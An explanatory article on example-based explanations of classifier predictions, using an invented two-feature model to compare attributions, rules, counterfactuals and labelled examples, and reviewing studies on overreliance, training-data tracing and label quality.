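# Example-based explanations of AI predictions: the predicted class, other classes and true labels

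## Ways to explain a single prediction

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by showing other cases, usually real ones from a dataset. For example, software that classifies a photographed mole as benign might also show the doctor a few similar earlier photographs, each with its biopsy finding. Researchers in explainable AI have several other ways to explain a prediction, most of which use the features of the input rather than past cases.

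The models concerned are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes an input made up of features, such as a blood pressure reading or the pixels of an image, and predicts which of a fixed set of classes it belongs to. Developers fit the classifier to a training set, a collection of cases for which somebody has recorded the right answer, called the true label (or ground truth). The true label comes from a source other than the model, such as a biopsy or the repayment history of a loan. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the predictions depart from the true labels. The input whose prediction someone wants to understand is the query case. Usually nobody has its true label yet.

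Some classifiers need little explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a formula a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. They would rather developers replaced black boxes than explained them, partly because an explanation added afterwards can mislead. Explanations of a black box can be global, covering the model's overall behaviour, or local, covering a single prediction.

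A local explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Faithfulness is hard to guarantee because, as Liao and Varshney (2021) point out in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, most techniques for explaining a trained model involve some approximation. They also review experiments in which explanations gave people unwarranted trust in a model. Such trust can lead to overreliance, which means accepting the model's prediction when it is wrong.

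### A model with two features

An invented case, small enough to check by hand, makes the different kinds of explanation easier to compare. The model has two features, x1 and x2, and two classes. It predicts B if x1 + x2 is above 12, and otherwise A. The query case is (5, 5), whose sum is 10, so the model predicts A. Six other cases have true labels, and the letter in each name gives the label. In order of their distance from the query case they are:

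| Case | (x1, x2) | Sum | Prediction | True label | Distance from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | (5.5, 5) | 10.5 | A | B | 0.5 |
| a1 | (5, 6) | 11 | A | A | 1 |
| a2 | (3, 5) | 8 | A | A | 2 |
| b2 | (8, 5) | 13 | B | B | 3 |
| a3 | (1, 2) | 3 | A | A | 5 |
| b3 | (8, 9) | 17 | B | B | 5 |

Distance here is straight-line distance. For example, case a3 is 4 units from the query case on x1 and 3 on x2, so its distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. The model classifies five of the six cases correctly and misclassifies only b1, the query case's nearest neighbour.

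### Attributions, rules and counterfactuals

Users want different things from an explanation, and one way to sort the methods is by the question a user might ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up such a matching and used it in interviews with 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. In outline, with the inputs and outputs of each form alongside:

| Form | Takes | Returns | Question |
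|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | the model, the query case and usually a baseline input | a score for each feature | Why this prediction? |
| Rule explanation | the model, the query case and a stock of possible conditions | a condition under which the model gives the same prediction | Why this prediction, and what could vary without altering it? |
| Counterfactual | the model, the query case and a measure of distance | a changed query case with a different prediction | What would have to change to get the other class? |
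| Example-based explanation | the query case, a pool of other cases and a way to choose among them | a few of those cases | Why this class, or why not another, depending on the choice |

A feature attribution is a score for each input feature that shows how much the feature moved the prediction. Moved from where, though? Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, stress that every additive method compares the query case with some reference point, the baseline. Most of the methods aim for scores that add up to the gap between the two outputs:

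φ1 + φ2 = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x is the query case, x′ is the baseline, φ1 and φ2 are the scores, and f is the number the model computes before it picks a class. In the invented example, f is the sum x1 + x2. The baseline is (6, 6) because its sum is exactly the threshold of 12. The query case has a sum of 10, so the two scores must add up to −2. Lowering x1 from 6 to 5 reduces the sum by 1 whether x2 is 6 or 5, and the same is true of x2 for either value of x1. Both scores are therefore −1, which means that, relative to the threshold, both features move the prediction towards A by the same amount.

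Features are easy to score when a model adds their effects. When features interact, the effect of changing one depends on whether the other has already changed. The widely used method SHAP handles this with the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Liao and Varshney describe another common method, LIME, which adds a little noise to the query case to create neighbouring inputs, then fits a simple linear model that mimics the original model on them. The linear model's weights are the scores.

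The choice of baseline can change both the signs and the ranking of the scores. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the invented model and query case give +5 and +5. The signs have flipped, although the prediction is still A. Sarpong and Commey show a change in ranking with a model that multiplies its two features, using the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, each feature scores one half. With (1, 0), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines. The survey also cites a test by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A list of scores is therefore close to uninterpretable without its method and baseline, and a lay user will rarely see either.

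Rule explanations do not need a baseline. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) define a rule explanation as a set of conditions on the features such that the model always gives the target output when an input meets all of them. Their example is a lender's model that rejects every applicant without a job, whatever the other features are. For the query case (5, 5), one such rule is "if x1 and x2 are both at most 6, the model predicts A". Two such numbers cannot add up to more than 12, so the rule holds for every input that meets its conditions.

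That makes the rule exact. Many methods don't require exact rules. Anchors, a well-known one, looks for rules that hold with high confidence. Confidence here is the share of cases meeting the condition for which the conclusion also holds, while support is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. Among the six labelled cases, a1, a2, a3 and b1 meet the condition and the model predicts A for each of them, so confidence is 100 per cent and support is two thirds. But the true label of b1 is B, so the rule matches the model's prediction for that case but gives the wrong class.

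Exact rules are also rarely unique or complete. The rule "x1 at most 5 and x2 at most 7" covers the query case just as well. The input (3, 8) gets A because its sum is 11, but neither rule covers it.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the query case that the model would classify differently. The standard example from lending is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 20 per cent higher. Developers usually look for the smallest such change. The model predicts B only when the sum is above 12. From (5, 5), the nearest point on that threshold is (6, 6), about 1.41 away, so the counterfactual lies just beyond it, for example at (6.01, 6.01). If only x1 can change, the nearest option is about (7.01, 5), roughly 2 units away. Changing few features therefore conflicts with staying close to the query case, and somebody has to decide which matters more to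 the user. Rorseth and colleagues add that a prediction can have many valid counterfactuals, which may contradict each other and overwhelm the reader.

The point (6, 6) has appeared as a baseline, as the corner of a rule and as the edge of a counterfactual. This is partly because the model is so simple, but these forms of explanation also overlap in general. Rorseth and colleagues cite work showing that rules essentially subsume counterfactuals, since both describe which feature values lead to which output. All three explanations of the prediction for (5, 5) came from the formula alone, so relabelling b1 as an A, or deleting all six cases, would not change the attributions, the rule or the counterfactual.

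### Kinds of example

Example-based explanations show actual cases, which can be chosen for many different reasons. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) give the fullest classification in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that draw on real training cases. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) give a simpler one in *EUCA*, a design framework. They reduced the technical literature to twelve forms of explanation that need no technical knowledge and tried them out as prototype cards with 32 laypeople. The two classifications match on the broad kinds of example, but their definitions do not always pick the same case in the invented data.

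Similar cases, the simplest kind of example, are those closest to the query case by some measure. The measure may compare the raw features, as in the table of distances, or embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents inputs internally. Jin and colleagues define similar examples by closeness alone, so the model's predictions for them may match its prediction for the query case or differ from it. Neighbours selected in this way, whatever their class, are unfiltered neighbours, and for (5, 5) the first three are b1, a1 and a2. Poché and colleagues also start from closeness, but they think similar examples should reassure the user about the prediction, and that a supposedly similar case for which the model predicts something else is merely confusing. That is reasonable if the aim is reassurance, but a user who is trying to find out whether the prediction is wrong may need the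 confusing case most.

Prototypes are cases that represent a class or a whole dataset. Jin and colleagues call them typical examples and define them as the cases for which the model gives the prediction the highest probability. If the invented model assigns A a higher probability as the sum falls, its most typical A is a3, at (1, 2). The survey describes prototypes as cases from a dense region of the data, and one standard way to find them is to take the medoid of a group, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Among the three cases with true label A, the medoid is a2. A "typical" case can therefore be extreme or central, depending on the method. Researchers sometimes show prototypes together with criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent poorly. Many prototypes serve as global explanations because the selection doesn't use a query case. They become part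 of a local explanation when a system shows the prototypes of the predicted class.

A counterfactual case, or nearest unlike neighbour in older terminology, is the nearest real case for which the model predicts something different. For the query case, this is b2, which is 3 units away, more than twice as far as the counterfactual, the invented input just beyond (6, 6). Such a gap is typical because real datasets are sparse in most places, and Poché and colleagues quote the remark that "good natural counterfactuals are hard to find". But a real case is plausible by definition, whereas programs that generate new images or records often produce ones that could not occur.

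The counterfactual example is b2, even though b1 is much closer and has the other label, because the survey's definition uses the model's prediction, and the model predicts A for b1. Liao and colleagues define the counterfactual example by a different "record from the prediction", and if the record is the true label, the nearest one is b1. In law, the recorded outcome is the natural choice. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe systems that search a database of precedents for the most similar one in which the court reached a different outcome. The two definitions differ on exactly those cases in the pool that the model misclassifies.

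Semi-factual cases show how much could change without altering the prediction. They have the form "even if", rather than the "if only" of a counterfactual. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, give the example of Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and whose bank has accepted his request for a loan of 20,000 dollars. The bank would have accepted even if he had asked for 65,000 dollars, but it would have refused 70,000. A good semi-factual tends to be a large change, ideally in one feature, that doesn't alter the outcome, whereas a good counterfactual tends to be a small change that does. The semi-factual therefore suggests that the feature matters less than the user thought.

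In the survey's basic formula, a semi-factual case is the farthest case with the same prediction as the query case. Applied literally to the invented data, the formula picks a3, which is useless because it lies away from the threshold, and nobody would wonder whether an input with much lower values still counts as A. Poché and colleagues therefore propose that the case should also lie near the decision boundary (the line where the model switches class) and in the direction of the nearest unlike neighbour. Case a1 comes closest to the boundary, with a sum of 11, and case b1 lies exactly on the line from the query case to b2, but no labelled case does well on both counts. The invented input (7, 5) does better. Its sum is exactly 12 and it still gets A, so x1 could rise by 2 without changing the prediction. Generated cases also seem to do better at scale. When Aryal and Keane gathered about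 10,000 of the best semi-factuals that eight methods had produced on seven datasets, most were generated rather than existing cases.

The remaining kind is influential training cases, the ones that most affected the model's output for the query case, whether or not they resemble it. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing such cases, defines the exact influence of a training case as the loss on the query case after removing that training case and refitting the model, minus the loss before. A positive value means that the training case was helping. Refitting the model once for every training case takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate influence instead, and the estimates raise problems of their own. Only cases from the training set can have influence, whereas a similar case can come from any pool. The invented model has no influential cases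 because nobody trained it, and its threshold of 12 is given.

Influence estimates have also been used for example-based explanations of language models. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) starts with the entire training set ranked by estimated influence on one prediction, and studies how to reduce that ranking to between 1 and 25 examples, few enough for a person to read.

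### Where the taxonomies disagree

The division into attributions, rules, counterfactuals and examples is common but not settled. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses it and adds a fifth type, explanations based on concepts such as "striped" or "wheel". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead treats the search for influential training cases as a form of attribution, because it scores training data the way feature attribution scores features. This makes sense mathematically, but a user who sees five old cases on a screen is looking at examples, however the system ranked them.

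Papers also classify rules differently. Jin and colleagues class them as global explanations, while Liao and colleagues list local rules that fit a particular input. Rules can be either global or local, and "x1 and x2 both at most 6" is local in the sense that it had to cover (5, 5). More surprisingly, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, lists anchors as an example-based method, alongside prototypes and influence functions. Rorseth and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both treat anchors as rules.

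The disagreement with practical consequences is over whether generated counterfactuals, inputs like (6.01, 6.01) that an algorithm has made up, count as examples. *Comparables XAI* (2026) includes them, alongside prototypes and nearest neighbours. Jin and colleagues note that a counterfactual can be presented as features, a rule or an example. They choose the example because a statement about one changed feature makes sense only if the user knows that everything else stays the same, and a complete case shows that. Poché and colleagues define example-based explanations as those given in the form of a data point, which would include generated cases. They nevertheless leave such cases out of their survey because of doubts about plausibility and because generating them usually means using one model to explain another.

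Nematov and colleagues take the opposite view. They describe counterfactuals as "imaginary instances" that essentially offer a feature-based explanation, because the user learns which feature values matter to the outcome. They therefore divide methods into model-based ones (which approximate the black box with a simpler model), feature-based ones and example-based ones. A later chapter by Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2026), *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, keeps that division.

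For generated counterfactuals, AIDE seems to have the better argument. The point (6.01, 6.01) shows that both features would have to rise by slightly more than 1, which is information about features that the formula already contained. Its class, B, is the model's own output for an input that nobody has ever observed. Case b2 is a real case whose label was recorded without consulting the model, so the label can confirm or contradict the model's prediction there. The opposing view has some merit when the inputs are images, because a generated picture and a real one look like the same kind of thing to a viewer. That is a reason to mark the generated picture clearly, but it still has no true label.

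Real labelled cases of any kind can also be sorted by class. A normative example comes from the class the model predicted, and a comparative example is a similar case from another class. The terms come from *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019). Prajescu and Confalonieri liken normative examples to plain precedents with the same outcome and comparative examples to counterfactual ones, except that nobody has checked the factors one by one. For the query case (5, 5), with classes assigned by true label, the normative examples in order of distance are a1, a2 and a3. The nearest comparative example is b1, half a unit away, which a system that shows only normative examples will never display.

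## What the true label on an example adds

The true label of b1, the misclassified case next to the query case, is the only sign in the invented example that the prediction for (5, 5) might also be wrong. No attribution, rule or counterfactual could have provided it.

### Faithful explanations of wrong predictions

The query case has no true label yet. The prediction is right if the label turns out to be A and wrong if it turns out to be B. The feature scores, the rule and the counterfactual are the same either way.

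A user who has only these explanations therefore can't tell a right prediction from a wrong one, even if the explanations are perfectly faithful to the model. Checking whether the model matches the world requires a fact that the model did not produce, such as a true label.

The rule for (5, 5) shows the difference in numbers. Its conclusion matches the model's prediction for all 4 of the labelled cases it covers, but the true label for only 3 of the 4. Methods for finding rules normally report a figure of the first kind. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define the precision of a rule as the probability that the model gives the same prediction for a random input that meets the rule as for the query case:

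precision = P(prediction for z = prediction for x | z meets the rule)

Here x is the query case and z is the random input. They set the required precision at 0.95. The definition doesn't use true labels, and for text it couldn't, because their program makes the inputs z by swapping words in the original sentence, and these new sentences have no true labels. One of their rules for a lending model is that a credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". The 0.95 refers to what the model predicts for such borrowers, although the rule reads like a finding about the borrowers themselves. The share of them who actually paid late or defaulted could be a good deal lower.

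Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, turned the argument into a theorem. They distinguish the task decision boundary, which separates inputs by true label, from the model decision boundary, which separates them by prediction. The model is wrong wherever the two disagree. According to the theorem, if a person already sees the prediction and has no knowledge of the task, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot further improve their understanding of the task boundary or of the model's errors. The proof relies on the fact that the model and the input together determine the explanation, so given both, the explanation is statistically independent of the true label. The theorem also assumes that the prediction is the best answer the model can give, so it does not cover a model that predicts A while its internals contain a better answer.

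In one illustration, an alien who knows no human language has to sort texts by topic with a model's help. The explanation highlights "basketball" as the reason for the prediction "sports". The alien can learn from this how the model behaves, but the highlight doesn't help it judge whether the text really is about sports, because the word is just a string of bits to it.

Most users know something about the task, so true labels are not their only way to catch an error. Ribeiro and colleagues report a rule from a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested. Under this rule, the model predicts re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. A reader can object to that without seeing any labelled cases. Faithful scores and rules can reveal a bad prediction to someone who knows which features should matter. Labels matter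 more when the user knows little about the task.

An experiment by Chen, Feng and colleagues gives some idea of what people do without such knowledge. They asked 242 people to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, and showed them predictions and feature scores that the researchers had constructed. For 106 participants, they renamed the two features "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 70.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for those who could see what the features were. The experiment doesn't directly test the theorem, as the researchers say, but it suggests that people with no other information tend to follow the prediction.

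They also separate tasks in which people's own judgments serve as the true labels, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which people can't reliably supply the answer, such as spotting fake reviews. This distinction also affects how much a label adds to an example. The label "dog" adds almost nothing to a photograph of a dog, which the viewer can already see, while a biopsy result for a photographed mole adds information that even a specialist may not be able to see in the picture.

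The theorem does not cover labelled examples because their labels do not come from the model. Each label is the value of the task boundary at a point near the query case. To apply that information to the query case, the user still has to assume that similar cases tend to have similar labels, but this is a much weaker requirement than knowing how each feature should count.

### Rules with accuracy figures and examples without labels

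An explanation can in principle use true labels without showing examples. Anyone with labelled data can test a rule on it and print the result underneath, such as "matches the true label in 3 of 4 cases". Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend something similar. They discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, partly because the paid writers who produced the fakes in the dataset were writing about Chicago hotels. An explanation could highlight the word and add that the model is, say, 90 per cent accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. This would give the user some information about errors without an example.

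The gap is in how people usually present these explanations. The design framework of Jin and colleagues, for instance, lists the model's performance under "supplementary information", apart from the forms that use features and rules, so a designer can easily include either without the other.

Unlike a labelled neighbour, an accuracy figure doesn't show the user how close an error is to the query case. The figure of 3 in 4 gives a3, which is 5 units from the query case, as much weight as b1, which is half a unit away, so the user can't see that the one error is nearby. But an accuracy figure based on a thousand cases is far steadier than the labels of two neighbours. A system with enough data could reasonably show both.

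Labels can matter for counterfactuals too. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) were worried about generated counterfactuals that owe their class to a quirk of the classifier. They trained a deliberately crude random forest of only three trees on a two-dimensional toy dataset, and it was 98 per cent accurate on held-out data. Near one query case, however, they found a small region that the forest assigned to the other class even though it contained no training case of that class. A search for the nearest counterfactual could easily land there and return a change that nothing in the data supports.

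They therefore call a counterfactual justified only if a continuous path leads from it to a training case of the same predicted class without crossing the model's boundary, and the model classifies that training case correctly. In the invented example, suppose b2 at (8, 5) were a training case. The coordinates sum to more than 12 at every point on the straight line from (6.01, 6.01) to b2, so b2 would justify the counterfactual. This test checks the region where the counterfactual lies against labelled data. It can't raise doubts about the prediction for (5, 5), and it could never use b1, because the definition admits only cases that the model classifies correctly.

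Examples are often shown without their true labels. *Comparables XAI* describes a basic display that reports only the model's prediction for a similar case. In such a display, the three nearest neighbours of (5, 5) would appear as A, A and A. This shows only that the model treats similar inputs alike, as expected of a model that adds two numbers, but it can look like strong support for the prediction. The neighbours' true labels are B, A and A. Nematov and colleagues similarly complain that most influence-based methods sort training cases into helpful and harmful ones without relating this to the cases' true labels.

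A system can also show the true labels without the predictions. The user then knows that b1 is a B, which is some evidence about the class of the query case, but doesn't know that the model called it an A. The user needs both the label and the prediction to see that the model made a mistake on an example near the query case. The designer has to decide whether the user should judge the case, the model or both. If the user is to judge the model, the display has to show the prediction with the label.

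### How much a neighbour's label is worth

The label on b1 does not establish the class of (5, 5). The true boundary might run between the two points, or the class might depend on something that neither feature records. Somebody may also have mislabeled b1, which is a problem for whoever assembles the pool of examples to address.

How strongly the labels point to a class also depends on how one adds them up. *Comparables XAI*, which deals with numerical predictions such as prices, combines the known values of several similar cases into an average weighted by similarity:

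estimate = Σ(similarity × value) / Σ(similarity)

If we count B as 1 and A as 0, and define similarity as one divided by distance, the three nearest neighbours have weights of 2 for b1, 1 for a1 and 0.5 for a2. The formula then gives an estimate of 2 / 3.5, or about 0.57, which leans slightly towards B. An unweighted count gives one B out of three, which leans towards A. Using the model's predictions in place of the true labels gives 0, which shows no disagreement. A person looking at three labelled cases informally does a similar calculation, and two careful people could reach different conclusions.

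A deeper objection is that, if the neighbours are training cases, the model was already fitted to their labels, along with thousands of others, and still predicts A. Seeing two of those labels generally doesn't justify replacing the model's prediction with the nearest one. A single neighbour is usually a worse guide than a decent model, so a user who overrode the model whenever the nearest label disagreed would probably lose accuracy.

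The better defence of labelled neighbours is that they help the user, who already has the prediction, judge whether it is wrong in this case. Even the best single predictor available can fail more often in some regions than in others, and mistakes on neighbouring cases are evidence that the current case lies in a region where it does. Whether people can notice that evidence, and whether it is strong enough to be useful, are empirical questions.

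### An experiment with labelled neighbours

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed 26 people labelled neighbours and compared these examples with feature scores from LIME. (The paper with the theorem has a different Chen as first author.) Half the participants used nine facts about a person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, to judge whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The other half read short online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The predictions came from random forests, which were 80.8 per cent accurate on held-out data for income and 75.4 per cent for biographies.

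After five practice cases with feedback, each participant decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same 16 in a new order, now with the model's prediction, and explained their reasoning aloud as they decided. Eight of the cases came with LIME scores and eight with the two nearest neighbours from the training set, each shown with the model's prediction and the true label. The researchers chose 10 cases that the model got right and 6 that it got wrong, so the model alone scored 62.5 per cent.

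| Way of deciding | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Person with prediction and feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with prediction and labelled neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Copying the nearest neighbour's label | 63% | 60% |

When people saw neighbouring examples with their true labels, they did better than they had alone and better than the model. They also did better than they would have by copying the nearest example's label, so they must have been combining the information in some way. In the researchers' regression, the gain over deciding alone was marginally significant for income (p = 0.07) and significant for biographies (p = 0.04). The researchers call this analysis exploratory and ask readers to look at the trends rather than the p-values.

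The paper also breaks the decisions down by whether the model was right, whether the person had been right alone, and what the display contained. I added these counts across both tasks. When the prediction was right, people decided correctly in 114 of 130 cases with neighbours and the same number with feature scores. When it was wrong, they decided correctly in 34 of 78 cases with neighbours and 16 of 78 with feature scores. The whole difference between the two kinds of explanation therefore comes from overreliance.

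Part of that difference existed before people saw the explanations. Of the cases the model got wrong, people deciding alone had been right on 38 of the 78 they later saw with neighbours and 31 of the 78 they later saw with feature scores. The number of correct decisions fell from 38 to 34 with neighbours and from 31 to 16 with feature scores. The labelled neighbours let people gain from the model's correct predictions without losing much on its wrong ones, but on balance they did not make people more accurate than they had been alone where the model was wrong.

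Sorting the decisions by how many of the two neighbours the model had misclassified shows how this could have happened:

| Prediction for the query case | Neighbours the model got wrong | Decisions | Correct alone | Correct with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong | One | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Neither | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| Right | Both | 0 | – | – |
| Right | One | 37 | 22 | 27 |
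| Right | Neither | 93 | 66 | 87 |

The model was wrong on both neighbours in 23 of the 78 decisions where its prediction for the case itself was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. People decided correctly in 20 of those 23 cases, and the recordings of their reasoning include remarks that the predictions for the examples were completely off. Several people who had been wrong on their own changed their minds and got the case right, against the model's prediction.

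Displays with one misclassified neighbour did not help to tell wrong predictions from right ones, as they made up about 28 per cent of both (22 of 78 wrong and 37 of 130 right). When the prediction was wrong, people who saw one of these displays were correct in only 5 of 22 cases, compared with 10 of 22 when they worked alone. The invented example would be such a display if it showed two neighbours, because b1 is misclassified and a1 is not. On these numbers, b1's label by itself would hardly have changed the odds that the prediction for (5, 5) is wrong.

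Participants caught only 9 of the 33 wrong predictions shown with two neighbours that the model had classified correctly. Predictions were wrong less often in such displays, at 26 per cent (33 of 126) against 37.5 per cent of all displays. But some participants took two correct neighbours as a reason to accept the prediction, and 26 per cent is a high error rate to accept without further checking.

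People also used the labels in ways that these counts don't measure. In one case, the model predicted "teacher" for a biography, but both neighbours had the true label "professor". The participant noticed that all three biographies mentioned sophisticated art venues and correctly chose "professor". The labels helped the participant work out which feature mattered, so they added to the kind of task knowledge that users need according to the theorem.

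The feature scores, which are computed entirely from the model, can also signal errors. This complicates the argument that only outside facts can reveal them. Chen, Liao and colleagues marked the displays in which the scores for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out, and found such displays for 41 of the 78 wrong predictions and 23 of the 130 right ones. I think the theorem still holds on its own terms, but only because it treats the knowledge that balanced scores go with errors as something the user supplies.

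Participants overrode the wrong prediction in only 9 of the 41 cases with nearly balanced scores and 7 of the 37 others, about the same rate. An example that shows a wrong prediction next to the true label is much easier to read than a set of bars whose scores roughly cancel.

The study has serious limits as evidence about labels. It had only 26 participants, and each made eight decisions with neighbours, so the 208 decisions are not independent. Of the participants, 73 per cent had graduate degrees and 42 per cent considered themselves experts with machine-learning tools. Such people know what a misclassified training case means, but a loan officer or a patient may not. Talking aloud probably made them more attentive than they would be at work. They had also decided every case once before, which may have strengthened their own opinions, although the researchers report that participants often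 didn't recognise the repeats.

The researchers also included far more errors than users would normally meet. On held-out data, these models were wrong in roughly 20 per cent of cases. At a 20 per cent error rate, if the pattern in the table still held, the share of clean displays with a wrong prediction would fall from 26 to about 13 per cent. The result for two misclassified neighbours would also look less perfect in a larger sample, because zero out of 130 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 per cent, even if we generously assume the decisions were independent.

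The counts also don't establish that the labels caused the good decisions. The 23 cases with two misclassified neighbours were easier to begin with, since people working alone had been right on 15 of them, a higher rate than for the other wrong predictions. The rise from 15 to 20 is better evidence than the 20 by itself, especially as the numbers fell in the other two groups. But the experiment compares labelled neighbours with LIME scores, and no participant saw neighbours without their labels, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the neighbours themselves.

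### Passages from a language model's training text

Some tools now show a language model's answers alongside documents from its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that searches the full training data of the Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes public. The largest model it covered at the time had 3.2 billion training documents. The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well they match the user's prompt and the whole answer. The process takes about four and a half seconds for a typical answer.

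In their fact-checking example, an Olmo model connects the Space Needle in Seattle with the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the same words in training documents. Nobody has checked those documents for accuracy, although the result looks much like a prediction with a labelled example beside it. During the main phase of training, the recorded answer is whatever word comes next in the text, so if a web page has the wrong date, training treats that date as the correct answer. A verbatim match shows that the model's words also occur in its training data, but both can be wrong.

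Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as supporting evidence or as the cause of the answer, and they note that some web sources may be unreliable. The tool links to the original page so that users can judge the source for themselves. In the evaluation, a language model acting as judge gave the top document an average score of 1.82 out of 3 for relevance. The evaluation did not measure whether the documents were true.

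A small part of the training data comes closer to having labels. The search includes 1.7 million documents from post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Some of these documents are problems with answers that a program can check. In another of the paper's examples, the model solves a competition math problem, and one step of its calculation, that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in this data. A user can confirm that step by doing the arithmetic. But post-training documents make up only about one in 2,000 of the documents searched, and a match with one of them doesn't guarantee that anybody checked that particular line.

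More recent tools also return matching text with no record of whether it is true. Ai2 built OlmoTrace into its Olmo 3 models, according to the announcement quoted on Simon Willison's blog. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) introduces SimpleTrace, which follows most of the same steps as OlmoTrace and also looks up the whole answer as a single string.

Tracing an answer to training documents by influence instead of by wording doesn't supply a label either. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes work by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty, who estimated how much training documents shaped a model's answers to benchmark questions about social situations. Unlike the benchmark questions, the articles, posts and pages that influenced the model come with no recorded answer. A high influence score means that a document affected the model's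 answer, and both true and false documents can do that.

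## Building a pool of examples and checking its labels

Most classification datasets have a recorded label for every case, but a developer who wants to show labelled examples still has to find out where the labels came from and how many are wrong. Knowing that the labels are described as "validated" isn't enough, because people use the word for anything from a biopsy result to the output of another program.

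### Where labels come from

| Source of the label | Example | Independent of the model being explained? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome observed later | A biopsy of a mole, or a borrower's repayment history | Yes, unless the prediction influenced the outcome |
| Agreement among experts | Several radiologists read the same X-ray | Yes, if they did not see the model's predictions |
| Crowd labels | Fifty people name the object in a photograph | Yes, on the same condition |
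| Task a user was given | A game asks for a drawing of a cat and stores the result as "cat" | Yes |
| Another model's output | A program reads a doctor's report and records "pneumonia" | Only if the two models do not share their mistakes |

An outcome observed later is usually the best label, but two datasets can look alike even if only one has such labels. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) compares two collections of skin photographs. The images in DermaMNIST come from clinical visits and have confirmed diagnoses. Those in Fitzpatrick17k come from two online atlases, and nobody has confirmed their diagnoses by examining tissue or otherwise.

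Expert agreement can be quite elaborate. For the chest X-ray dataset VinDr-CXR, as *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes, three radiologists independently marked each training image and five reached a consensus on each test image. But experts who agree have only read the same evidence in the same way. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays without the written reports and, separately, the 650 reports without the X-rays. A senior radiologist settled disagreements about the images. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

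κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For consolidation, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, the two radiologists' agreement was 0.94 when they labelled the reports. But agreement between the report labels and the image labels for the same patients was only about 0.22. The doctors who wrote the reports knew the patients' histories, unlike the people who labelled the images. Both sets of labels come from experts, so a display that calls a neighbour "expert-labelled" should also show what the experts were looking at.

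Labels from a user's task are independent of the model but can easily be wrong. QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches, labels each one with the word the player was asked to draw, regardless of how the sketch turned out. Similarly, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, typically reflect the search queries that retrieved the images.

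Labels are hardest to keep independent of the classifier's predictions when they come from another model. For several large chest X-ray datasets, software produced the labels by reading radiology reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report that concludes "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", for which the software recorded pneumonia. A classifier trained on thousands of such labels can learn the software's mistakes. If the same software labelled the pool, the classifier's predictions will then match the wrong labels, even though the classifier did not produce them.

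Human labels can lose some independence too. Volkov's team showed its annotators the 20 classes that a model ranked as most likely for each image. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) used the same kind of display and reports that it prevented many omissions but may introduce bias. That trade-off seems reasonable for a general-purpose dataset, but it would be a poor one if the suggestions came from the model whose predictions the examples are meant to test.

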